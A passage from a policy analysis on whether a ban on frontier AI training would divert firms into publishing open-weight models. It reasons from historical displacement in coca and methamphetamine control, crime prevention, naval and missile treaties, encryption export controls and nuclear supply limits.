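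Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement Anthropic published three days later. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he worries most about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing COVID-19 vaccines took years even under Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in both the United States and China.

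Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models, and closed developers such as Anthropic would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes.

Some evidence supports the letter's claim about defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet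 reliable.

Defenders can also use strong unpublished models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. This gives defenders a head start that publication would remove. However, it leaves out everyone the company does not select, and a government can cut off access, as happened to foreign users of Fable 5 in June. An open model remains available to a small hospital or a foreign university.

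Safety research is a stronger reason for open releases. Some experiments, including some by AISI's Model Transparency team, require access to a model's weights. But researchers can run many of these experiments on models that are already public, so another equally capable model adds little here too. A release helps them most when the model has abilities that earlier open models lacked, but such a release also carries the highest marginal risk.

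The benefit b could remain well above zero after m had fallen close to it, because open models can also help prevent concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The bar would give one project a legal monopoly on the most advanced models, so independent alternatives would matter more than they do now. Open-weight models below the cap could not match the project's best systems, but people and smaller countries could use them if the project refused them access. Another open model as strong as those already released would add a supplier and reduce dependence on any one developer, even where it gave attackers nothing new.

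## The balloon effect in drug control and policing

The best-known image of displacement, the balloon effect, comes from drug policy. When a government suppresses drug production in one place, production grows in another, as a squeezed balloon bulges elsewhere. The standard example is coca, the shrub used to make cocaine. Nearly all coca grows in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia.

### Coca in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia

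In 1990 Peru had more than half of the world's coca. Colombian traffickers dominated the trade in finished cocaine, but as late as 1995 they depended on Peru and Bolivia for two-thirds of their cocaine base, an intermediate product that arrived by plane. These figures come from the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Drug Intelligence Brief*. During the 1990s the governments of Peru and Bolivia destroyed coca fields, and the United States supported efforts to intercept the flights.

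The table shows the area under coca in hectares. The figures up to 2000 come from *Cultivation of Coca Bush in Hectares*, a table from the UN Information Service (UNIS) Vienna. The later figures come from the *World Drug Report 2014* by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

| Year | Peru | Bolivia | Colombia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 121,300 | 50,300 | 40,100 | 211,700 |
| 1995 | 115,300 | 48,600 | 50,900 | 214,800 |
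| 1998 | 51,000 | 38,000 | 101,800 | 190,800 |
| 2000 | 43,400 | 14,600 | 163,300 | 221,300 |
| 2004 | 50,300 | 27,700 | 80,000 | 158,000 |
| 2008 | 56,100 | 30,500 | 81,000 | 167,600 |
| 2012 | 60,400 | 25,300 | 48,000 | 133,700 |

Between 1995 and 2000, Peru and Bolivia together lost 105,900 hectares of coca and Colombia gained 112,400, or 106 percent of the loss. *Popping the Balloon Effect* (Windle and Farrell, 2012) reproduces the UN Development Programme's explanation that eradication in one area reduces supply and raises the price, which encourages people to plant elsewhere. Planting costs little because much of the land used for illegal crops has no clear owner. Colombia was also convenient for growers because the traffickers who bought the coca base were already there.

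Some of Colombia's growth might have happened without any pressure on its neighbours, so the 106 percent figure is not a measured displacement rate. Windle and Farrell cite Friesendorf (2005), who found that factors besides law enforcement moved the crop. The data are also rough. Colombia's recorded area rose by 57 percent between 1998 and 1999, which may partly reflect a change in how officials measured it. The American estimate for 2001 was 169,800 hectares, and the UN's was 144,800.

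After 2000, drug-control pressure moved to Colombia. By 2012 Colombia's coca area had fallen by 115,300 hectares, while Peru and Bolivia together had gained 27,700 hectares, equal to 24 percent of Colombia's loss. Peru had overtaken Colombia in coca area, as UNODC's *Divergent coca crop cultivation trends in the Andean countries* had warned it might, but the world's total coca area was 40 percent lower than in 2000.

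Area is a poor guide to the amount of cocaine, however. The *Coca Cultivation Survey 2009* (2010) estimates how much cocaine each country's crop could yield. Between 2000 and 2008, potential output fell by 245 tonnes in Colombia and rose by 231 tonnes in Peru and Bolivia. Peru and Bolivia therefore replaced 94 percent of Colombia's lost output but only 35 percent of its lost area. Part of the difference may come from revised estimates, since Colombia's potential output rose in 2004 although its coca area shrank. Still, the choice of unit can change the answer greatly. Counting the money or staff that moved into open-weight work would be like counting hectares, and could miss a large change in what the published models can do.

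Some displacement also happened inside Colombia. In 2008 the authorities pulled up 96,115 hectares of coca by hand and sprayed another 133,496, according to UNODC. Together that was more than twice the 99,000 hectares under coca at the end of 2007, yet the total fell only to 81,000 a year later. Farmers can replant a field or start a new one, and aircraft may spray the same field twice.

The cocaine trade can grow, unlike the fixed amount of air in a balloon. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts the world's coca area at a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost triple the 2014 figure. Colombia had 261,000 of those hectares, according to the Colombian research group Indepaz (2026). Production can also fall in one place without an equal rise elsewhere. Afghanistan banned opium poppy in 2022, and UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation* reports that the world's poppy area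 in 2025 was still 63 percent below its 2022 level.

### Trafficking routes in Mexico

Researchers can rarely prove that a crackdown in one place caused a change in another, because governments choose where to act. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) addresses this problem by comparing municipalities where candidates from the National Action Party (PAN) narrowly won mayoral elections in 2007 to 2010 with those where they narrowly lost. The PAN led Mexico's campaign against traffickers and its mayors supported it, but the winner of a close election is largely a matter of chance.

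Dell then modelled the road network. In the simplest version of the model, traffickers take the shortest route to the US border that avoids municipalities where a PAN mayor has just won a close election. Each new mayor changes the predicted routes. When a predicted route moved into a municipality, the value of the drugs police seized there rose by 18 percent. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing also rose, from 4.8 to 6.2 percent. Dell had not used the seizures to predict the routes, so the match is good evidence that crackdowns diverted traffic.

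The 18 percent is the increase in seizures along a new route, not the share of traffic that moved. Dell says estimating that share would require assumptions about cultivation and seizures that may be untenable. The drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter thinks the balloon metaphor does not explain the spread of Mexican trafficking into Central America. According to InSight Crime, he regards that shift as partial because Mexico remained the main route for cocaine into the United States.

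### Controls on methamphetamine ingredients

Governments can reduce the supply of methamphetamine, a synthetic drug, by restricting precursors, the chemicals used to make it. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the precursor supply by closing a company that had diverted these chemicals to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine afterward tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent.

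The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen months. Suppliers therefore replaced nearly everything they had lost, but the interruption prevented a good deal of harm in the meantime. MacAskill makes a similar case for slowing frontier AI by even a few months.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the laws' different starting dates to estimate their effect. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent. But the researchers found no evidence of a change in price, consumption or drug arrests, which suggests that users switched to methamphetamine from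 elsewhere.

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, identify Mexico as the source of the replacement supply. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray report their estimates in a review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* The controls more than doubled the cost of domestic production, but extra imports cancelled 62 to 83 percent of the effect on prices. Freylejer and Orr found that prices still rose by 30 to 55 percent, with the largest increases far from the Mexican border. Dobkin and colleagues instead found that prices did not change, but both studies conclude that outside supply replaced much of the lost production.

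The replacement may also have been more harmful. Midgette and Reuter (2024) link a rise in American methamphetamine deaths to the shift towards large producers in Mexico, which made the drug stronger, cheaper and easier to get. The cold-medicine laws were at most one cause of that shift. A more harmful replacement is like the dirtier foreign power plants in carbon leakage.

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and judged 14 of the controls effective. The successful ones removed an essential ingredient. Others failed because they covered chemicals that producers did not use, affected only small laboratories or left another source available. For example, American methamphetamine became purer after Canada introduced new rules, as Mexican producers filled the gap.

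Some effects lasted much longer than the one in 1995. In 2006 the United States began to regulate sodium permanganate, a chemical used in making cocaine. The price of cocaine doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 percent, and the studies found little or no recovery over five to eight years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine producers have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine producers and cannot move as easily. The researchers want confirmation from other countries, because a shortage in South America should have affected every country that imports cocaine.

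### How often crime moves

Windle and Farrell argue that the balloon metaphor implies complete displacement, in which every gram suppressed in one place reappears in another. Traffickers chose their original routes for good reasons, so moving takes time and money and loses them contacts. Some carry on at a lower level, and others give up. Farrell, who had used the term "balloon effect" uncritically in an earlier paper, now considers it misleading.

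Their paper lists ten types of displacement, including changes of place, time, method and type of crime. Each has an opposite, called a diffusion of benefits, in which enforcement also reduces crime it did not target. A farmer who sees the authorities destroy a neighbour's coca may decide not to plant any. People can also react before a measure begins. An AI company that expected to be barred might start a frontier training run early, since all three proposals would let it keep using the finished model.

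Windle and Farrell add a "containment hypothesis", that the drug trade would have grown much more without enforcement. Better farming methods, more international trade and the internet helped the drug trade expand. But they concede that nobody can know how large it would have been without enforcement, so the hypothesis is as hard to test as the claim that enforcement achieves nothing.

Research on policing offers better data. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes offences harder to commit through measures such as better locks, street closures and identity checks. The 102 evaluations that looked for displacement or diffusion contained 574 observations, of which 26 percent showed displacement and 27 percent showed diffusion. Windle and Farrell count by study instead,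 and report no displacement in 68 of the 102 and some diffusion in 39.

The table, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, breaks down 572 of the observations.

| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
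| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26 percent is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, so an observation counts the same whether 5 or 90 percent of the crime reappeared. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises readers to use the numbers only as a general guide. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare amounts, less crime moved to nearby places, on average, than the measures had prevented. All these figures may be too low, because offenders can move to areas or offences for which researchers have no data.

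Diffusion is common mainly in the row for place. In the other four rows combined, researchers saw displacement in 28 percent of observations and diffusion in 17 percent. These rows are closer to the displacement argument, in which a company changes what it makes rather than where it works.

The Center says displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, are familiar with an alternative, and have that alternative close at hand. People who offend for money are more likely to look for another source of it than people who act on impulse. A casual shoplifter will not travel to a distant supermarket just because the local one has installed cameras. By these standards, an excluded AI firm is a likely candidate for displacement, since it works for profit and already knows how to train models below the cap. But it also has other ways to earn money, including closed models and ordinary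 software.

### Drug producers and AI developers

| Feature | Drug production | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many farmers, laboratories and traffickers | Perhaps five to ten companies |
| Cost of replacing one | Low | Billions of dollars, plus scarce chips and experienced staff |
| Income from the displaced activity | Steady payments from users | Little directly from published weights |
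| Legal status of the displaced activity | Usually still illegal | Legal below the cap |
| Cost of another unit | More land, labour or chemicals | Almost nothing, since anyone can copy the weights |

New farmers and smugglers quickly replace those who stop, because users keep paying. Dell cites an estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of cocaine reduces consumption by only about 5 percent. Pressure on farmers also has little effect on what users pay. In a survey of Reuter's work, Aziani (2026) explains that costs early in the supply chain are small compared with the retail price. As an invented example, if coca leaf made up 1 percent of that price, doubling its cost would raise the price of cocaine by about 1 percent.

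This price mechanism, which drives the balloon effect in drugs, is weak for open-weight models. When one developer stops publishing, the people who download models do not start paying the others more. Another company will replace it only if it gains in some other way, such as by selling cloud computing. In this respect, excluded firms would probably turn to open weights less readily than the drug record suggests.

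A trafficker who moves still risks prison and has to find new partners in secret, while a firm barred from frontier training can legally publish a model below the cap using its existing staff. The obstacles that Windle and Farrell expect to discourage relocation would therefore be much smaller for the firm.

Advanced chips partly resemble precursor chemicals, since both are essential, hard to replace and made by few companies. But precursor controls take the ingredient away, while the bar would let an excluded firm keep its chips and restrict only the size of its training runs. The long-lasting effect of precursor controls on cocaine therefore doesn't show what the firm would do with its chips.

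### From drug figures to a displacement rate

When producers work for profit and have an alternative source nearby, the drug evidence suggests that between about a quarter and nearly all of the lost supply comes back. The low estimate comes from coca area after 2000, and the high estimates come from coca in the late 1990s and methamphetamine after 1995. The estimate for methamphetamine imports after the cold-medicine laws is in between. The crime reviews suggest lower rates, since most observations showed no displacement.

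None of these figures is a good estimate for a bar on frontier training. The drug studies follow a single product as its supply moves from one source to another, which in AI would most resemble frontier training that continued secretly or abroad. The displacement rate covers a switch to a different product. Evidence on such switches is thinner and suggests less displacement. Giommoni and colleagues found no sign that the successful precursor controls led people to switch to other drugs, and in the crime reviews a different offence replaced the original one in about a quarter of the observations.

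Even a low rate of displacement could matter more in AI than in drug control, because a published model can reach every attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government stops five coca farmers with equal fields, and each has a 20 percent chance of replanting elsewhere. On average, a fifth of the crop returns. If five excluded firms each have an independent 20 percent chance of publishing a model more capable than any already available, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will, and a single release is enough to give all attackers the new ability. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would make such a release much less likely at first.

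## Displacement under arms treaties and encryption controls

An arms treaty often limits one class of weapon and leaves others legal, whereas a drug law forbids the trade wherever it moves. A bar on frontier training resembles the treaty, since an excluded firm could still train any model below the cap. After twentieth-century treaties limited warships and nuclear missiles, governments spent money and engineering effort on weapons outside the limits.

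### Battleships and cruisers

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The three largest navies had to give up 70 capital ships, some old and others still only planned.

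The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, the smaller ships that navies used to protect or attack merchant shipping. The United States had proposed one, but Britain wanted 450,000 tons of cruisers for its empire and would have allowed the Americans only 300,000. The negotiators settled for limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

That maximum became the standard design, and within two years all five countries were laying down cruisers of that size. Britain and Australia eventually had 13 ships of the County class, which averaged 10,400 tons and carried eight 8-inch guns each. *Treaty Cruisers*, a U.S. Naval Institute article from September 1931, put the number of such ships in the world at about 70, ten times the number of battle cruisers. According to the article, the war had given European navies no reason to want this type, which was slower than many light cruisers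 and too weak to fight battleships. Navies felt they had to build it because it was the most powerful cruiser allowed and their rivals had it.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in April 1930, extended earlier limits. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, the British Commonwealth 15 and Japan 12. It also capped the total tonnage of cruisers with smaller guns, but designers could make each of those ships more powerful. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers each carried fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, and the American Brooklyn-class cruisers each carried fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. The treaty exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. Japan designed a class of torpedo boats to fit the exemption and armed them so heavily that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934.

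Navies would have built some large cruisers without the Washington treaty. Britain suggested the 10,000-ton limit partly to keep its Hawkins class, which had 7.5-inch guns, and the limit also suited American needs in the Pacific and existing Japanese plans. The treaty most clearly affected the cruisers' design, because five navies would hardly have chosen the same tonnage and gun calibre by chance. Its effect on the number of ships is less certain.

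Even if the treaty caused all 70 cruisers to be built, they added less tonnage than the navies gave up, since a capital ship was normally much larger than 10,000 tons. But the treaty did not cause all of that reduction either, because some of the old ships were due for scrapping anyway and tight budgets would probably have stopped some of the new ones.

The Washington treaty also redirected some effort on purpose. Each country could turn two of the capital ships it had to give up into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted two unfinished battle cruisers, the Lexington and the Saratoga. The treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental, yet in the Second World War carriers proved more important than battleships. A permitted technology that looks secondary when governments sign an agreement can later become more important than the one they meant to limit.

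### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the SALT I agreements of May 1972, which included a five-year limit on missile launchers. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives the ceilings as 1,054 American and 1,607 Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and 656 American and 740 Soviet launchers for submarine missiles. The limit did not cover how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries could fit their missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target.

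The table shows American missile warheads, using data from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. The number of American land-based missiles stayed at about 1,054 throughout.

| Year | On land-based missiles | On submarine missiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,096 | 4,452 | 5,548 |
| 1972 | 1,726 | 5,594 | 7,320 |
| 1975 | 2,251 | 6,586 | 8,837 |
| 1978 | 2,251 | 6,720 | 8,971 |
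| 1981 | 2,251 | 5,090 | 7,341 |

The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. By the end of 1987 it had 6,846 warheads on 1,392 of these missiles, an average of almost five each. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, attributes this growth to MIRVs, which SALT I did not limit and the 1979 SALT II agreement limited only moderately.

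The American figures give little support to Kieninger's argument that SALT I spurred the arms race. The total rose by 1,772 in the three years to 1972 and by 1,517 in the next three, so growth did not speed up after the agreement. The MIRV programme was also much older than the agreement. President Johnson authorised it in January 1965, and the first test followed in August 1968. By June 1969 the United States had flight-tested MIRVs seven times on its land-based Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more tests within a year. For the United States, at least, the agreement mostly failed to stop a buildup that was already under way.

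The limit on launchers may have had more effect on the Soviet Union. American planners had expected it to have at most about 550 land-based launchers in mid-1968. By October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527, and the number then stopped growing. Without SALT I, the Soviet Union might have fitted MIRVs to more missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited launchers partly because they could count them by satellite. They could probably also have monitored a ban on MIRV flight tests with satellites and radar, but only if the ban began before testing was complete. After that, inspectors would have had to look inside the missiles, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. Inspectors would face a similar problem with a training cap, because they can't easily measure improvements in data or training methods.

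President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger also wanted to keep MIRVs. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, likewise describes American arms control as steering competition towards American strengths. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", which was partly what Kissinger intended.

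### When a cap becomes a target

The two treaties suggest two ways excluded firms might respond to a bar, and a firm could do both. It could build up to the limit, as the navies did, because stopping at half the permitted computation would risk leaving it with a weaker model than its rivals. It could also follow the MIRV example and get more ability out of each permitted run through better data, algorithms and post-training.

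Neither treaty offers a parallel to releasing model weights. Navies kept the cruisers they built, and the Washington treaty forbade its members to give or sell any warship to a foreign navy, even a ship within the treaty's limits. The treaties therefore support the claim that excluded firms would work hard below the cap, but they provide no evidence about whether those firms would publish the results.

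Each extra cruiser made a navy stronger, but once one open-weight model is available, others of equal strength add little misuse risk. A race to the cap is therefore most dangerous before the first firms reach it.

Supporters of a bar can reply that they want companies to work hard below the cap. The navies built cruisers instead of battleships, and a cruiser could not do what a battleship did. Battleship construction resumed on a large scale only in the mid-1930s. Even the 1931 article, which argued against the treaty that it had pushed up spending, described the new cruisers as essentially defensive. A centenary article in War on the Rocks calls the treaty a hopeful example of how three great powers can regulate their competition. By the same reasoning, a bar would meet its main aim if companies competed fiercely over models too weak to escape human control.

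This reply works less well for MIRVs, because the permitted weapon made the original danger worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 100 missiles each and that an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy the other side's force, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 20 and have 80 left. Each side would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, which arms control was supposed to prevent.

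Whether a permitted AI model would be more like a cruiser or a MIRV depends on the cap and how fast algorithms improve. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, new models would at first be more like cruisers. Under a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP, several years of better algorithms could give permitted models the abilities that led governments to impose the bar. Neither example captures the added danger of publishing a model that is too weak to threaten human control but can still help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

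### American controls on encryption

AI models resemble encryption more than they resemble warships, because anyone can copy software. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Key length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Computers in the 1990s could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, but there are 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys.

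The US government feared that strong encryption would help foreign governments and criminals hide their messages. Until late 1996 it treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Commerce Department then took over export controls on civilian products and permitted exports with keys of up to 56 bits if the maker submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a way for a third party to unlock the data. In January 2000 it introduced much simpler rules, described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*. Throughout this period, American companies could sell strong encryption at home.

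The best-known encryption program of the period was PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for breaking the export rules but dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters also published its source code on paper. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

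PGP is the clearest case here of a proposed restriction that led a developer to give software away. Zimmermann later explained that the free release was prompted by a US Senate bill calling on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read users' messages. He wanted people to have strong encryption before any such rule took effect. A firm facing a ban on frontier training might similarly hurry to publish a model before the ban began. But Zimmermann was one person with a political aim and little revenue to lose, and a company with paying customers would have more reason to hesitate.

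### Whether the controls made foreign encryption grow

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey led from George Washington University, identified 805 encryption products made outside the United States. They came from 35 countries, compared with 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption methods with long keys. The researchers found the 149 additional products in three weeks, so the true number was probably higher. On average, the foreign products were similar in quality to American ones.

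Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP at the time. These interests are a reason to be careful with claims about what caused the growth, though they do not make the count wrong. Hoffman and colleagues leave the causes to future research, which would have to separate the effect of regulation from the growth of the internet and online trade.

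Some evidence does suggest that the controls created business for foreign firms. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland, Britain and Australia, sold a product called WebSecure that gave 128-bit protection to people whose American browsers had only the 40-bit export version. There would have been little demand for it without the American rules. Brokat, a German company, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. It won half the European market, according to a US advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues cite. Companies in Estonia, Finland and New Zealand also advertised that their products were free of American restrictions.

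Some American companies also moved work abroad. Hoffman and colleagues report that companies such as Sun and RSA bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. This is displacement by the restricted firms themselves, which the displacement rate is meant to measure. The survey does not include figures for the money or engineers involved. Brokat's growth was a different effect, since Brokat was a rival that won customers American firms could not serve.

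Other causes were probably important too. Most of the new products protected email and other communications, and demand for such products grew with internet use. Skilled cryptographers also worked in many countries. When the US government invited proposals for a new encryption standard in 1997, ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad. Foreign companies would therefore have made many of the new products even if American firms had been free to export.

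*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count after the government relaxed the controls in 2000. This allows a rough test of whether the controls were the main reason for foreign production. If they had been, the foreign share should have fallen.

| Survey | Foreign products | American products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
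| May 1999 | 805 | not updated | – |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 63% |

Between the 1999 and 2016 surveys, the number of foreign products fell but their share rose. The 2016 share is of all 865 products, including 15 with no known country of origin. The rise counts against the idea that foreign production depended on the controls, though it does not rule out a lasting boost to companies that began in the 1990s. The surveys used different methods, very few products appear in both, and Schneier and colleagues consider both totals lower bounds. They attribute the fall in foreign products to changes in the internet and the software market. At most, the surveys support the claim that the controls sped up some foreign work that would largely have happened anyway.

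The 1999 survey listed encryption products but not how many people used each one, so it cannot establish what Schneier and colleagues say it showed, that export restrictions did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption. American companies made the most widely used software, and the export versions of their browsers had weak encryption for years. A 1996 government study, cited by Hoffman and colleagues, also suggested that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving security in ordinary software. The controls probably delayed strong encryption for people who used whatever came with their computer, while anyone determined to hide something could download PGP. This is a poor result for misuse risk, since attackers are more likely than ordinary users to look for an alternative.

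The 2016 survey also shows how hard it is to withdraw published software. Of the 546 foreign products, 44 percent were free and 34 percent were open source. In 2014 the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, an open-source disk encryption program, stopped work on it. At least three successors, in France, Germany and Tanzania, carried it on, and a simple search found 182 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that contained copies of TrueCrypt. A model's weights could likewise survive after their developer closed or changed its policy.

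### Why nuclear supply limits held better

Limits on the supply of nuclear material and equipment have worked better than the encryption controls, though not perfectly. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common export conditions. These included inspections and restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two main routes to a bomb.

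President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Half a century later only nine had them. Supply limits were part of the reason, but alliances, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged many governments.

The histories of individual countries are better evidence. In 1978 France withdrew from an agreement to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan. Pakistan relied instead on uranium enrichment, using designs for centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that separate uranium) that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Pakistan had clearly shifted its effort from one route to the other, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries.

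Libya was one of the buyers. It obtained centrifuge parts and drawings of a bomb, but when it gave up its programme in December 2003 it was still far from producing enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Besides the information, it still needed thousands of precise machines and people who could keep them running. American and allied authorities had seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya that October.

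Nuclear weapons differ from encryption mainly because every bomb needs its own supply of scarce material. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as a rough measure of the amount needed for one weapon. A country that builds ten bombs needs about ten times as much, while ten million people can use copies of the same encryption program. Enrichment also requires specialised equipment from relatively few suppliers, and inspectors can visit the plants, whereas a programmer could write encryption software with only a computer and published mathematics.

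| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips, for large training runs |
| Cost of another copy | Kilograms of new material | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Makers of key inputs | A limited number of suppliers | Anyone with programming skill | A few chip companies |
| Recall after release | Possible in principle | Practically impossible | Practically impossible |

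Large open-weight models resemble nuclear weapons during training, because a run of 10^27 FLOP needs so many advanced chips that governments could probably find and control most of them. Hardware controls would be much weaker for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which is cheap and needs few chips. Once a developer has posted the weights, the model is more like encryption software, and users can copy it as easily as they copied PGP.

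The nuclear record therefore supports the bar on frontier training, provided the main chip-producing countries cooperate. It offers little reassurance about models that excluded firms can still legally train and publish.

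## Terms of a bar that change how much effort moves

A government that adopts a bar can also decide what happens to the people, money and chips that the bar frees. It could hire the researchers, test models before developers publish them, or restrict research and hardware as well as large training runs. Each of these terms weakens a different part of the argument that a bar would push effort into open-weight releases, but each also has drawbacks.

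### Hiring the researchers and paying the investors

The bar frees fewer resources if the joint project hires an excluded firm's staff and sells shares to its investors. Salaries would be a small part of the project's budget. Paying each of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki Data's count a hypothetical $1 million a year would cost about $21 billion annually. MacAskill expects a single training run to cost nearly 50 times that by the end of the decade.

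But the project might not need so many people, and each extra employee could leak its methods. Researchers who care about publishing might refuse to join. A well-funded project could also reach dangerous abilities sooner. In the plan Forethought published, MacAskill concedes that larger training runs would speed up AI development, but accepts this in return for more control over it.

Companies that buy shares under MacAskill's plan must agree to follow the project's rules. The project could add a rule on publishing models below the cap, but a company that preferred to publish could choose not to buy shares.

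The length of the bar also affects how much effort moves. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the cap, but warns that AI developers might use that period to prepare for larger efforts. A firm that expected to return to frontier training in three years would want to keep its researchers, and open-weight models could give them work. It would also have a reason to keep its best methods secret until then.

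### Cheap access to the project's models

Gomes argues that if governments that restrict access also subsidise monitored cloud services, more users will stay where auditors can see them, and those who leave will mainly be people who want to avoid oversight. Gomes would still prefer to let developers publish weights and to build safeguards into the chips that run them.

Like the subsidised cloud services, cheap, supervised access to the project's models would reduce ordinary demand for open-weight models, and with it one reason for excluded firms to build them. But attackers are among the people who want to avoid oversight. If nine in ten ordinary users switched and no attackers did, open-weight models would lose most of their users while misuse stayed the same. Low prices would also reduce what excluded firms could earn from closed models, which could make them more willing to release their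 weights.

The project would have to pay for the subsidy and guard against customers who distil its models. Access might also be unreliable, because MacAskill would offer it only to countries in good standing and only for models the project chose to release. A country that lost its standing would have to look elsewhere.

### Tests before publication

Requiring a licence to publish weights would directly regulate the step that creates the misuse risk. CFG proposes that a risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how openly a developer releases a model. An article in Just Security, a website on national-security law, also recommends basing each model's mode of release on its risks.

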